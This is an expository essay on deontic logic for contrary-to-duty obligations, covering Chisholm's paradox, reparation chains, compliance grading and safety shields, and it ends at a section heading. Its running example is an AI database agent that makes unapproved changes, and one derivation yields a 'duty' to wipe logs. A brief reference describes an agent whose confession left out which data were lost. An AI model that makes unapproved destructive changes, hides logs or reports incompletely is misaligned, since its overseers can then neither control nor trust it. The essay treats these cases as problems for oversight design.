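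Suppose you have decided not to keep your promise, though you still could. Your ideal obligation is to keep it and not apologise, while your actual obligation is to apologise. The two do not contradict each other because they are different kinds of obligation. The logic gives the two conditional sentences the same form, can state that you have violated a duty, and covers cases that don't involve time or action. The Internet Encyclopedia describes these features as attractive but raises the question of which kind of obligation should guide action, since nobody can follow both. If actual obligations should, then deciding to break a promise is enough to replace the duty to keep it with a duty to apologise, even though you could still change your mind. This would be a serious defect for an AI agent. An agent that had decided to make an unapproved change, but had not yet made it, would have an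 actual obligation to carry out the repair and only an ideal obligation to refrain from the change.

The formal system has its own difficulties. It assigns to each context, which is a set of possible worlds, the propositions that are obligatory in that context. Carmo and Jones published versions of the system in 1997, 2002, 2013 and 2022, with different selections from a list of conditions, including these:

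- (a) Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- (b) Whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on which worlds of that context it includes.
- (d) If Y is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either Y holds or the world lies outside the original context.
- (e) A proposition that is obligatory in a context remains obligatory in every narrower context where it is still possible.
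- (f) A proposition that is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the two taken together.

In 2017 the mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen found that condition (e) conflicts with the others. A theorem in Kjos-Hanssen (2026), *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, states how bad the result is. If a system contains (a), (b), (d) and (e), then once an agent has violated a duty, everything it can still do becomes obligatory. The database agent illustrates this in four steps:

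1. The agent ought not to make an unapproved change.
2. Leave out the worlds where it makes such a change and wipes the logs. By (e), the ban still holds in this narrower context.
3. Put those worlds back. By (d), the agent ought either to make no unapproved change, or to make one and wipe the logs.
4. Now consider only the worlds where it has made the change. By (e) and (b), it ought to wipe the logs.

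Von Wright's formula of 1951 had led to the same place.

Carmo and Jones revised their system in 2022. Kjos-Hanssen shows that (b), (e) and (f), which the revised system still contains, are enough to produce a smaller anomaly. James is taking an exam with the grades A, B, C, D and F. If his grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and if it is C or D, it ought to be C. By (b), the grade ought to be "A or C" in both cases. By (f), it ought to be A or C given that it is A, B, C or D. By (e), the same holds given that it is B, C or D, because C is still possible. A is now ruled out, so by (b) his grade ought to be C, even though he could get a B. Similarly, an agent choosing among four backups could conclude that, with the newest one gone, it ought to restore from the third newest rather than the second newest.

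Van der Torre and Tan had diagnosed this mistake in 2000. The derivation weakens "A" to "A or C" and then moves to a narrower context where C is the only disjunct left. Hansson's ranking blocks the derivation because condition (e) fails. Among all four grades, "A or C" is obligatory only because A is the best grade, but among B, C and D the best grade is B.

The 2026 paper also sorts every finite model of the strongest system, that of 1997, into three kinds. In the first, there are no obligations. In the second, the only obligatory propositions are those that already hold throughout the context. In the third, a single world is forbidden, and the only duty is to avoid it. Such a system cannot represent even the first two rules for the database agent, because the ban on unapproved changes excludes at least two worlds, one where the agent restores the data and one where it does not. Kjos-Hanssen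 checked the mathematical claims in Lean, a proof assistant, so there is little doubt about the theorems. The results count against these sets of conditions, but the distinction between actual and ideal obligations might still work with others. Weaker sets do better. The smallest model that satisfies (b), (d), (f) and a basic pair of primary and secondary duties amounts to Hansson's idea that a proposition is obligatory if it holds in all the best worlds of the context.

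### The pragmatic oddity

A consistent logic can still produce the pragmatic oddity, such as a single duty to keep a promise and apologise for breaking it. This happens when both duties are in force and the logic always combines two duties into one. For the database agent, the oddity would be a single duty to make no unapproved change and to report the unapproved change it made.

Several answers to Chisholm run into this problem. One reads "if" as a counterfactual conditional, so that sentence 3 means that if Jones were not to go, he ought not to tell. The Internet Encyclopedia derives the odd duty from that reading in a few lines. It finds the same problem in John-Jules Meyer's dynamic deontic logic of 1988, where an act is forbidden if doing it leads to a state marked as a violation. The odd duty does not follow from Meyer's formulas for the first three sentences, but his basic system cannot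 state the fourth, that Jones has stayed at home. Meyer suggested adding a predicate for acts already done, which lets the logic state the fourth sentence, but the odd duty then follows.

The temporal, contextual and two-operator logics avoid the problem by assigning the duties to different times, contexts or kinds, and input/output logic avoids it by removing the broken duty from the output. Guido Governatori, Silvano Colombo Tosatto and Antonino Rotolo think the two duties can be in force together without being separated. They object only to combining them into a duty to do both, since nobody can comply with it. A logic could never combine duties at all, but then an agent with a duty to back up a table and a duty to migrate it would never have a duty to do both. Xavier Parent and van der Torre had suggested combining two duties only if neither depends on the violation of the other. Governatori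 and his colleagues turned this suggestion into a mechanism for the 2020 DEON conference, whose proceedings Liu, Marra and colleagues (2021) edited as *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*.

They work in defeasible deontic logic, a rule-based logic in which a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. A proof in this logic is a numbered list of conclusions. It may combine Op and Oq into O(p ∧ q) only if ¬p does not appear before the line with Oq, and ¬q does not appear before the line with Op. For the agent that has to report its change, the proof begins like this:

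1. O¬c, from the ban.
2. c, a fact.
3. Ot, from line 2 and the rule that an agent which has made an unapproved change must tell the owner.

The violation c must come before Ot because the rule for Ot needs c. The logic therefore does not combine O¬c and Ot. The same holds for secondary duties written with ⊗, an operator that links a duty to what the agent owes if it violates that duty.

Suppose the company also requires a daily report from every agent, and requires the same report after a breach. A proof can then derive O¬c from the ban, and the duty to report from the daily rule, before c appears. So the agent ought to make no unapproved change and to send the report. This is sensible because a well-behaved agent would do both. The conclusion holds as long as one proof reaches it without using the breach, even if another proof uses it.

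The method also detects less obvious ways that a duty can depend on a violation. A breach may establish an intermediate fact from which the duty follows, or it may only remove an obstacle to the duty. Suppose the agent ought to lock a table, a maintenance window would normally cancel this duty, and an unapproved change ends the window. No rule leads from the change to the duty, yet the duty is in force only because of the change. The direct test of independence is to delete the violation from the facts, together with any rule that could establish it, and check whether the duty still follows.

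Governatori and Rotolo presented a first version of their approach in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*. In *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity* (2022), they and Colombo Tosatto set out three general requirements for a solution: it should belong to a general account of contrary-to-duty reasoning, use non-monotonic methods and be feasible to compute. That paper replaces the earlier approach with a bottom-up one, and the journal version, *Avoiding pragmatic oddity* (2024), presents the new approach as a guide to efficient implementation.

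This answer is attractive for an agent because it keeps the broken duty on the list and still gives an instruction. But a planning program that searches for actions to satisfy every listed duty at once will fail, because no such actions exist. The program would also have to identify which duties it can no longer fulfil.

### Versions that a computer can run

A full ranking is impractical to write down. With 30 yes-or-no features there are more than a billion combinations. Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, use conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which store a preference for each feature separately. Each preference holds "all else being equal" and may depend on other features. Their example is a town of cat lovers that bans dogs, requires a fence around any house with a dog, and forbids fences elsewhere. The network contains three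 preferences: no dog over a dog, a fence over no fence if there is a dog, and no fence over a fence if there is none. Comparing situations that differ in one feature at a time produces the ranking, from best to worst:

1. No dog and no fence.
2. No dog, but a fence.
3. A dog and a fence.
4. A dog and no fence.

The same method, applied to Chisholm's set, produces the ranking at the start of this section. Chisholm's sentences leave open whether going unannounced comes second, third or last. The network ranks it second because going is better than staying when all else is equal.

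That is not always the right choice. In the database case, the network ranks a needless restore with no unapproved change above an unapproved change that the agent has fully reversed. But the restore may wipe out a day's bookings, and the reversed change may have done no harm. The network records which of two options is better, but not by how much. It can also leave situations unranked. If an agent must break one of two unrelated rules, the network does not determine which. Calegari and colleagues also restrict the language to duties about single features, such as having a fence, so it cannot express duties about alternatives, such as having either a fence or a sign.

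Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*. Answer set programming (ASP) expresses rules and constraints so that a solver can find every consistent set of facts that satisfies them. Gupta and colleagues encode a duty as a constraint that eliminates any set of facts in which the duty is unmet. Without exceptions, such constraints would make violations impossible, so the duty to go applies unless other rules establish that Jones does not go. If the program contains the fact that he stays at home, the only admissible result is that he stays and does not tell. In the dog example, the encoding correctly returns a dog with a warning sign.

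Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their simple approach drops a violated obligation, which they consider similar to what a human would do. If Jones has not yet decided, and the program may choose freely whether he goes and whether he tells, the solver finds two admissible results: he goes and tells, or he stays and does not tell. The program does not rank the first above the second, so an agent that used it for planning could satisfy every constraint by choosing to stay at home.

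They encode an exception in the same way. Their example is the rule that one should not eat with one's fingers, except when eating asparagus. Someone who eats asparagus by hand has broken no rule, whereas Jones has broken one, but both programs switch off a constraint. Van der Torre (2013), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, distinguishes the cases by treating an act contrary to a duty as a violation unless a more specific duty overrides it. He draws on law, where criminals should have few opportunities to excuse themselves by calling their behaviour exceptional. The same should hold for an agent with write access to a database. A programmer could repair part of the encoding by having the solver record a violation whenever it drops a constraint because a duty has been broken. Gupta and colleagues show a version in which a named flag marks the duty as ignored.

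Every answer in the table below can represent Chisholm's four sentences without contradiction, though the temporal one must be extended to handle the original story. The answers differ in what they provide after a breach.

| Answer | Instruction after the breach | Dog and warning sign | Pragmatic oddity | Broken duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansson's ranking | conditional only | handled | avoided | remains as a plain duty |
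| Duties with times | yes, once the breach is settled | disputed | avoided | lapses, but was in force earlier |
| Contexts of violation | yes, marked as secondary | handled | avoided | remains |
| Constrained input/output logic | yes | handled | avoided | missing from the output |
| Actual and ideal obligations | yes, but a decision to break the rule is enough | handled | avoided | remains as an ideal duty |
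| Defeasible logic with the independence test | yes | handled | avoided | remains |
| CP-nets | the best option still open, if the network ranks it | handled | cannot arise, as each duty concerns one feature | shows as a lower rank |
| Answer set encoding | yes | handled | avoided | dropped, unless the programmer records it |

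## Reparation chains and graded compliance (2006 to 2020)

Most of the logics above keep the ban on unapproved changes and the duty to restore the data as separate rules. *Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) combines such rules into a single rule, usually called a reparation chain, that lists the alternatives in a fixed order. The chain is written with the operator ⊗, which Governatori and Rotolo had introduced in 2002 in *A Gentzen System for Reasoning with Contrary-To-Duty Obligations*. A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory and that, if the agent violates A, B is obligatory and makes up for the violation. In A ⊗ B ⊗ C, doing C makes up for a violation of B.

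The reason for merging norms comes from Makinson, who held that a logic of norms must consider each norm as part of the system it belongs to. On this view, a parking ban with a fine attached is a single norm, and someone who looks at the ban alone misses part of its meaning.

### An ordered alternative

An ordinary "or" does not capture the order of the chain. As before, let c stand for "the agent changes the production database without approval" and r for "the agent restores the data". In propositional logic, "¬c or r" is equivalent to "r or ¬c", and an agent that leaves the database alone satisfies it no better than one that changes the database and then restores it. Making the disjunction obligatory does not help, because O(¬c ∨ r) already follows from the ban on c, as does von Wright's formula for commitment.

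Governatori and Rotolo describe ⊗ as a disjunction whose order matters. In ¬c ⊗ r, making no unapproved changes to the database comes first, and restoring it is the next best thing. Reversing the order gives a different and foolish rule, r ⊗ ¬c, under which the agent ought to run a restore and, if it does not, ought to refrain from unapproved changes.

Restoring the data does not cancel the ban either. Governatori and Rotolo do call a secondary duty a special kind of exception, which sounds like the confusion that Prakken and Sergot warned against. But they agree with Prakken and Sergot that a norm stays in force when someone violates it, whereas the general rule that birds fly gives way for a bird that does not. By "exception" they mean that the agent still has an acceptable option, at a lower level. They define three levels for a state of affairs, judged against a chain whose conditions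 hold:

- The state is ideal if the agent does what the first link requires.
- It is sub-ideal if the agent violates the first link but does what a later link requires, having violated all the links before it.
- It is non-ideal if the agent violates every link.

A state is non-ideal for a set of rules if it is non-ideal for any one of them. It is sub-ideal for the set if it is sub-ideal for at least one rule and non-ideal for none. An agent that changes the database and then restores it is therefore in a sub-ideal state and never gets back to an ideal one.

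### The rules for ⊗

The 2006 system derives statements of the form Γ ⊢ A, which means that A is obligatory under the conditions Γ. If Γ is empty, the duty is unconditional. The language has simple sentences, negation and ⊗, but no "and" or "or". Two negations cancel out.

In its simplest form, the introduction rule for ⊗ is:

- From Γ ⊢ A and Δ, ¬A ⊢ B, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ A ⊗ B.

In words, if A is obligatory, and some other rule requires B of anyone who violates A, then B is the reparation for A. The general form can insert a duty further along a chain:

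- From Γ ⊢ A ⊗ B₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Bₙ ⊗ C and Δ, ¬B₁, …, ¬Bₙ ⊢ D, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ A ⊗ B₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Bₙ ⊗ D.

Here a rule requires D of anyone who has violated all the links B₁ to Bₙ, so D may directly follow them. A and C may be absent.

The elimination rule deals with chains that disagree:

- From Γ ⊢ A ⊗ B ⊗ C and Δ ⊢ A ⊗ ¬B ⊗ D, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ A ⊗ C.

The two chains share A and then require opposite things, so the rule drops the opposed links. Suppose one policy requires the agent to restore the data after an unapproved change, and another forbids this so that investigators can examine the database. From ¬c ⊗ r and ¬c ⊗ ¬r, the elimination rule yields ¬c with no reparation. Governatori and Rotolo see no contradiction, because both policies are consistent with the ban and each merely stops the other from serving as a reparation. But an agent that has made the change is in a non-ideal state whatever it does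 next, since it must violate every link of one chain. The company would surely want a warning about these policies before an agent gets into that position.

Several equivalences complete the system, with ⊥ for a contradiction and ⊤, as before, for something always true.

| Equivalence | Reason |
|---|---|
| A ⊗ (B ⊗ C) ≡ (A ⊗ B) ⊗ C | Only the order of the links matters, not their grouping. |
| A ⊗ B ⊗ A ⊗ C ≡ A ⊗ B ⊗ C | An agent that reaches the second A has already violated A. |
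| A ⊗ ¬A ≡ ⊤ | Violating A is the very thing that the second link requires, so every state fulfils the chain. |
| A ⊗ ⊥ ≡ A | Nobody can fulfil a contradiction, so A has no reparation. |
| ⊥ ⊗ A ≡ A | The first link is impossible, so A is the only option. |

### Merging the three database rules

With t for "the agent tells the owner which data are lost", the three rules combine as follows:

1. ⊢ ¬c: the agent must not make an unapproved change.
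2. c ⊢ r: if it has made one, it must restore the data.
3. c, ¬r ⊢ t: if it has made one and does not restore the data, it must tell the owner which are lost.
4. ⊢ ¬c ⊗ r, by introduction from lines 1 and 2, because c is the violation of ¬c.
5. ⊢ ¬c ⊗ r ⊗ t, by introduction from lines 4 and 3.

Line 5 contains everything in the other four lines, so one can discard them. Lines 1 and 4 are its opening links, and lines 2 and 3 state what it requires of an agent that has already violated those links. Governatori and Rotolo call this relation subsumption. They show that one should discard rules only after all the merging is complete, because a rule that one chain already covers may still extend another.

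Merging the rules into a chain changes how an agent's state is classified. If the rules stay separate, an agent that makes an unapproved change and then restores the data has violated line 1, which provides no reparation, so its state is non-ideal. If they are merged, the same state is sub-ideal. Governatori and Rotolo think only the second classification is right, because they hold that a ban and a duty that responds to its violation must form one regulation.

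### Chisholm, Forrester and genuine conflicts

Chisholm's three duties are ⊢ g, g ⊢ t and ¬g ⊢ ¬t, where g again means that Jones goes and t that he tells his neighbours he is coming. The duty to go and the duty not to tell if he stays merge into ⊢ g ⊗ ¬t, while g ⊢ t remains separate. Jones stays at home, so g ⊢ t does not apply. If he tells his neighbours, he violates both links of the chain. If he keeps quiet, he violates only the first and his state is sub-ideal, so he ought to keep quiet. He has no duty to tell them, because the rules for ⊗ do not include deontic detachment.

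The system is less helpful to Jones before he decides. Governatori and Rotolo define what ought to be done, given some facts, as the smallest additions to those facts that make the state at least sub-ideal. Without any facts, the two such additions are that he goes and tells, or that he stays and keeps quiet. Gupta and colleagues' answer set program produced the same pair. Governatori and Rotolo say that one must then pick the most ideal state, which is not always possible. They suggest that a measure of the degree of violation might help, but leave it for later work.

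Forrester's rules, with m for "Smith murders Jones" and m′ for "Smith murders Jones gently", merge into ⊢ ¬m ⊗ m′. If Smith commits the murder, he ought to do it gently, but no duty to murder follows. Deriving that duty requires the premise that a gentle murder is a murder, which the 2006 language cannot express. Governatori and Rotolo do not consider this a real problem. They suggest replacing m′ with m, which gives ¬m ⊗ m. This chain is equivalent to ⊤, so every state fulfils it. The replacement therefore removes the contradiction but also the ban on murder. The original chain is the better representation, although it avoids the paradox partly by leaving out the premise that a gentle murder is a murder.

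In this system, two rules are in genuine conflict when one requires A, the other requires its opposite, the conditions of both can hold together, and neither duty has a reparation. For example, a customer has asked a company to delete her records today, but auditors have forbidden the company to delete any. If d means "the agent deletes the records today", the rules ⊢ d and ⊢ ¬d yield a conflict, written ⊥. If the company adds a rule that an agent that does not delete the records must tell the customer why, the duty to delete has a reparation and the conflict disappears. The agent can then keep the records and tell the customer why, which is ideal under the auditors' rule and sub-ideal under the duty to delete.

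This non-monotonic reasoning resolves the conflict a little too easily. The auditors' rule overrides the customer's request only because someone wrote a fallback for her rule and not for theirs, and that person may not have been deciding which matters more. Governatori and Rotolo treat conflict resolution as a separate problem, for which one can add any method.

### Finding the link in force

Defeasible deontic logic supplies one such method. Its rules have conditions on the left and a duty or a chain of duties on the right, and a list of priorities records which rule wins when two of them clash. Governatori (2013), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, uses a logic of this type, called FCL, to check whether companies' procedures comply with regulations. To conclude that the database agent ought to restore the data, a program has to establish that:

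1. the conditions of some rule that contains r hold;
2. every link before r in that rule is obligatory, and the facts violate it;
3. every rule that requires the opposite of r either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule.

In the chain ¬c ⊗ r ⊗ t, the ban on unapproved changes (¬c) applies from the start. If the agent makes such a change, the duty to restore (r) comes into force. The duty to tell (t) comes into force only if the agent also violates the duty to restore. The ban still applies after the agent breaks it, so the agent has both the broken duty and the new one, which raises the question of the pragmatic oddity.

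An outage shows why it matters to check that the earlier links are obligatory as well as violated. Suppose the company adds a stronger rule: during an outage the agent must switch the production database to its standby copy without waiting for approval, and if it does not, it must call an engineer. The switch is an unapproved change, so during an outage the new rule defeats the ban. An agent that makes the switch has made c true without violating any duty, so it has nothing to restore. A program that checked only the facts would find c, move on to the next link and require the agent to undo the emergency switch.

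Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations*, state both versions as axioms:

- From a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ and ¬a₁, …, ¬aₖ, infer Oaₖ₊₁.
- From a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ and Oa₁ ∧ ¬a₁, …, Oaₖ ∧ ¬aₖ, infer Oaₖ₊₁.

They explain that the version without the Os suits someone who thinks a defeated rule can still generate its later duties, and the version with them suits someone who thinks a defeated rule has no effect. They do not choose between them. For an agent with write access to a database, the version with the Os is safer, because an exception to the ban then doesn't trigger the duties that follow a violation.

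### Grading an agent's log

Governatori's work on business processes also turns these ideas into grades of compliance. In *The Journey to Business Process Compliance*, Governatori and Sadiq (2009) observe that organisations often design their procedures separately from their legal and contractual obligations. Governatori later adopts that paper's method of checking a procedure against the rules before anyone uses it. A program called Regorous generates every sequence of tasks that the procedure allows. For each task, it records what has changed, works out which duties are in force, and marks each duty as fulfilled, violated or pending. It then checks whether anything has made up for the violations. Governatori says the same method can replay a log of past events, which is how an auditor would use it on an AI agent.

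A log needs deadlines, which the 2006 system did not have. Immediately after an unapproved change the agent has not yet restored the data, but it has not yet violated the duty to restore them either. Governatori distinguishes a maintenance obligation, which the agent must meet at every moment while it is in force, from an achievement obligation, which it must meet at least once before a deadline. The ban on unapproved changes is a maintenance obligation. Restoring the data and telling the owner are achievement obligations. Suppose the company allows one hour for the restore and one more hour for telling the owner if the restore has not succeeded. Here are three logs:

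1. At 9:00 the agent asks for approval. At 9:20 the owner grants it, and at 9:25 the agent changes a table.
2. At 9:00 the agent changes the table without approval. At 9:10 it starts a restore, and by 9:30 every row is back.
3. At 9:00 the agent changes the table without approval. At 9:10 it starts a restore, which fails. By 11:00 it has told nobody.

| Log | No unapproved change | Restore by 10:00 | Tell the owner by 11:00 | Verdict |
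|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fulfilled | not in force | not in force | fully compliant |
| 2 | violated at 9:00 | fulfilled | not in force | compliant after reparation |
| 3 | violated at 9:00 | violated at 10:00 | violated at 11:00 | non-compliant |

Governatori calls a log strongly compliant if it contains no violations, and weakly compliant if it contains violations but the agent has made up for all of them.

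Weak compliance can be a lenient standard, as a change to the end of the third log shows. Suppose the agent tells the owner at 10:30 exactly which rows are gone. Governatori counts a violated duty as compensated if the agent meets the duties that make up for the violation, or compensates for failing to meet them. Telling the owner thus makes up for the failed restore, and the compensated restore makes up for the unapproved change, so the log is weakly compliant although the data are lost. Governatori also mentions a stricter definition, under which a reparation counts only if the agent carries it out, and this makes the log non-compliant. Either way, the agent would have to name the rows, which the PocketOS agent did not do in its quoted confession.

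Each of these verdicts also covers only one log. In Governatori's sense, a procedure fully complies only if every possible way of carrying it out complies, and partially complies if at least one does. The first log therefore shows only that the agent can follow the rules. Its next run may go differently, and although Regorous lists all the possible runs of a fixed procedure in advance, nobody can do this for an AI agent.

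### Duties that persist after violation

Some duties continue after their deadline is missed, and Governatori calls these perdurant. His example comes from the Australian telecommunications industry's 2012 consumer code, which requires a supplier to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days. A supplier that misses the deadline has violated the code but must still acknowledge the complaint. *Evaluation of Compliance Rule Languages for Modelling Regulatory Compliance Requirements* gives another example, in which a buyer who fails to pay an invoice for an online purchase on time must still pay it.

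The duty to restore should be perdurant too. Otherwise an agent whose restore failed at 9:10 could let the 10:00 deadline pass, send the owner a list of lost rows, and ignore a backup that turned up at noon. If the duty persists, the agent owes both the list and the restore after 10:00. Where no backup exists, someone has to end the duty explicitly, which FCL has mechanisms for.

A trial of Regorous suggests that a regulation may rely far more on duties that persist after a violation than on explicit reparations. In 2012 Governatori's team translated the complaint-handling section of the telecommunications code into 176 rules by hand and used them to check the procedures of a company subject to the code. Only 5 of the 90 distinct achievement obligations in the translation ended when someone violated them, and there were only 2 compensations. The program found breaches that the company's analysts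 had not known about, and it checked the largest procedure, with 41 tasks, in about 40 seconds. However, the trial covered only one section of one code, and the tool's own developers ran it.

### What a chain means

Possible-worlds semantics has trouble representing compliance through compensation. The chain ¬c ⊗ r forbids unapproved changes (c) and requires an agent that makes one to restore the data (r). If the agent makes an unapproved change and then restores the data, Governatori and colleagues still regard the resulting world as legal, because the agent has compensated for its violation. In the usual semantics, however, whatever happens in some legally acceptable world is permitted, so unapproved changes would be permitted, which contradicts the ban. Governatori's argument against using temporal logic for norms rests on a similar difficulty.

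Erica Calardo, Governatori and Rotolo proposed a different semantics in 2014, which the 2016 paper extends. Each world has a collection of sequences that represent the norms in force there. The chain ¬c ⊗ r ⊗ t is true at a world if that world's collection includes the sequence whose members are, in order, the set of worlds where ¬c is true, the set where r is true and the set where t is true. A separate collection contains the obligatory propositions. An obligation therefore exists because a norm generates it, and unapproved changes are no longer permitted merely because a legal world contains one.

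In the 2016 paper, Governatori and colleagues separate norms from the obligations they generate, then add axioms to connect them. One axiom makes the first link of every chain obligatory. Another, called shortening, allows dropping the last link, so ¬c ⊗ r ⊗ t implies ¬c ⊗ r. They prove that their basic systems and several extensions are sound and complete, which means that each system's axioms prove exactly the formulas true in all models with the corresponding properties. These results give little help in choosing axioms, because each condition on the models closely copies an axiom. They leave that choice to future work.

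Shortening also causes a problem when these axioms are combined with the grades of compliance. An agent that breaks the ban and fails to restore the data, but tells the owner, is in a sub-ideal state under ¬c ⊗ r ⊗ t. However, shortening makes ¬c ⊗ r a norm too, and the agent has violated every link of that chain. Repeated shortening makes even the bare ban ¬c a norm, and under that norm nothing compensates for a breach. An auditor must therefore grade an agent by the longest chain, as the 2006 system does by discarding the shorter ones.

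Lang, in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, a paper for the DEON conference of 2020, asks how much of this apparatus one needs. Timo Lang translates each chain into ordinary formulas with the operator O. For the database agent, the translation is:

O¬c ∧ (c → Or) ∧ ((c ∧ ¬r) → Ot)

Lang proves that the chain and its translation generate the same obligations in any circumstances. More generally, if chains occur in a formula only as assumptions, the formula is provable with the rules for ⊗ exactly when its translation is provable without them. Programmers can therefore use existing provers for modal logic to find out what an agent is obliged to do. Lang also shows that deciding whether such formulas are valid is coNP-complete in the basic system, as is deciding validity in ordinary propositional logic.

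However, the translation is not equivalent to the chain, and Lang proves that no translation could be in the basic system. He compares a ⊗ ¬a with a ⊗ ¬a ⊗ b. Nobody can violate both a and ¬a, so the duty b never comes into force, and the two chains generate the same obligations. If every chain were equivalent to some formula about obligations, it would be provable from the basic axioms that the shorter chain implies the longer one. Lang constructs a model with two worlds in which the axioms hold and this implication fails.

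Adding two axioms makes chains definable, so that every chain is equivalent to its translation. One is a version of the 2006 introduction rule, which builds longer chains out of conditional duties. The other turns every obligation Oa into a chain with the single link a. Lang is unsure whether definability is desirable, since it leaves chains with no independent role. But anyone who accepts the introduction rule and still wants chains to mean more than their translations has to explain why an obligation should not count as a chain of one link.

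Lang's result does not cover the 2014 axioms, which keep the equivalence of a ⊗ ¬a with ⊤. That equivalence conflicts with the later axiom that the first link of every true chain is obligatory. If a ⊗ ¬a is always true, then a is obligatory, whatever a is, and by the same argument so is ¬a.

### Secondary duties that repair nothing

The chain ¬m ⊗ m′ gives a gentle murder the same grade as an unapproved change that the agent has completely reversed, even though murdering someone gently does not make up for murdering him.

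Governatori and Rotolo also discuss Marvin Belzer's 1987 Reykjavik scenario, where the verdict is even stranger. Someone must not tell a secret to Reagan and must not tell it to Gorbachev, but if he tells one of them, he must tell the other. Merging the rules produces two chains: do not tell Gorbachev, or else tell Reagan; and do not tell Reagan, or else tell Gorbachev. If he tells both, each leak counts as the reparation for the other, and the state is sub-ideal. It is hard to see how a second leak makes amends for the first, though telling both may be better than telling one.

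A defender of chains could reply that "sub-ideal" only means second best. Governatori allows for this, saying that compensations can specify less ideal outcomes as well as penalties. But he also says that processes with compensated violations are still compliant, and by that standard a gentle murderer weakly complies with the ban on murder.

The 2016 paper by Governatori and colleagues contains a better reply, because it describes compensatory duties as only a sub-class of contrary-to-duty obligations. One can then use chains for duties that repair a violation and write the others as separate conditional rules. Smith has an unconditional duty not to murder and a conditional duty to be gentle if he does, and nothing he does afterwards compensates for the murder. The 2006 system cannot keep these rules separate, because its introduction rule turns any duty that responds to a violation into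 a reparation. The basic axioms in the 2016 paper include no such rule.

Under Lang's translation, the chain ¬c ⊗ r ⊗ t and the three separate database rules impose the same duties on the agent at every point, so an agent that only needs to know what to do next could use either. The claim that r makes up for c affects only the grade. Someone has to decide whether each secondary duty counts as a reparation, and this can be hard. In one of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, a mother tells a boy who has eaten the guests' cake to buy another or apologise. They count both as reparations, although an apology does not replace the cake.

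Telling the owner which data are lost does not bring them back, so the company might keep ¬c ⊗ r as a chain and write the duty to tell as a separate rule. An agent that fails to restore the data is then non-compliant whether or not it promptly reports the loss. That seems right about the database but unfair to the agent that reported. A list of unmet duties would distinguish the two agents, which the three grades cannot do, because the silent agent has violated all three duties and the other only two. The separate constants added to Anderson's reduction recorded the same information.

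### Requiring both a restore and a report

Like the three original rules, the chain ¬c ⊗ r ⊗ t also doesn't require an agent that restores the data to mention the change, so an agent that restores it and stays silent is compliant after reparation. The second log above may describe such an agent.

This is an objection to one particular chain, and the formalism has an answer. Governatori and Rotolo allow several chains to begin with the same duty, and after a violation the agent owes the next link of each. With n for "the agent notifies the owner of the change", the company can write:

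- ¬c ⊗ r ⊗ t
- ¬c ⊗ n

An agent that restores the data silently is in a sub-ideal state under the upper chain and a non-ideal state under the lower one, so it is non-compliant overall. Governatori's 2013 definition gives the same result more directly, because it defines a compensation as a set of duties and requires the agent to meet or compensate for each one.

The 2016 language also permits "and" within a link, so the company could instead write ¬c ⊗ (r ∧ n) ⊗ t, but this works less well than two chains. An agent that restored everything but failed to notify the owner would violate the middle link, and its next duty would be to list the lost data, even though no data was lost. Two chains let the company set separate fallbacks for a failed restore and a failure to notify. For example, it could extend the notification chain to require the agent to suspend its own access if it has not notified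 the owner.

Neither version determines whether the agent should notify the owner before starting the restore. The order of the links shows which outcome is preferable, and r and n are both due as soon as the agent breaks the ban. A company that wants to be notified before the restore has to set deadlines, for instance by making the notice due immediately and the restore due within the hour.

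## What action vetoes leave out once a rule is broken (2014 to 2024)

A reparation chain specifies what an agent ought to do after a breach, but it does not make the agent do it. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) defines regimentation as making violations impossible. It contrasts this with sanctions such as fines, which work only if the system can observe the violation.

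A veto is a form of regimentation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes one such veto for reinforcement-learning agents, a shield computed from a formal safety specification before the agent starts to learn.

### How a shield works

A designer writes the specification in linear temporal logic (LTL). A formula of LTL is true or false of a path, which is an infinite sequence of states. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has operators for time:

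- Gp: p is true now and at every later step.
- Fp: p is true now or at some later step.
- Xp: p is true at the next step.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and at all times between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each new setting of the valve must last at least three seconds, to limit wear. The rule for closing the valve is

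G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

which means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps. The shield is built as follows:

1. A program translates the specification into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the path step by step and enters an error state when the path breaks a rule. For the valve rule, it has to keep track of how long ago the valve last moved.
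2. The designer supplies an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that describes roughly what can happen next, such as how far the water can rise in a second.
3. The program combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment chooses what the agent observes, and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the safety automaton enters its error state. The game for the tank has 602 states.
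4. The program finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does within the limits of the abstraction.
5. In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game in the winning region.

The resulting shield for the tank blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The tank still has room at 94 litres, but once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, and in that time 6 litres could flow in and none out.

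A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

For the database agent, the ban becomes G(change → approved), where "change" means that the agent changes the production database. Suppose a migration script always runs to the end once started, and its third step changes a production table. If the agent has no approval, the shield has to block the start of the script. A confirmation step that checked only the current action would allow the first two steps and then could not stop the script at the third.

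### What the shield does after a breach

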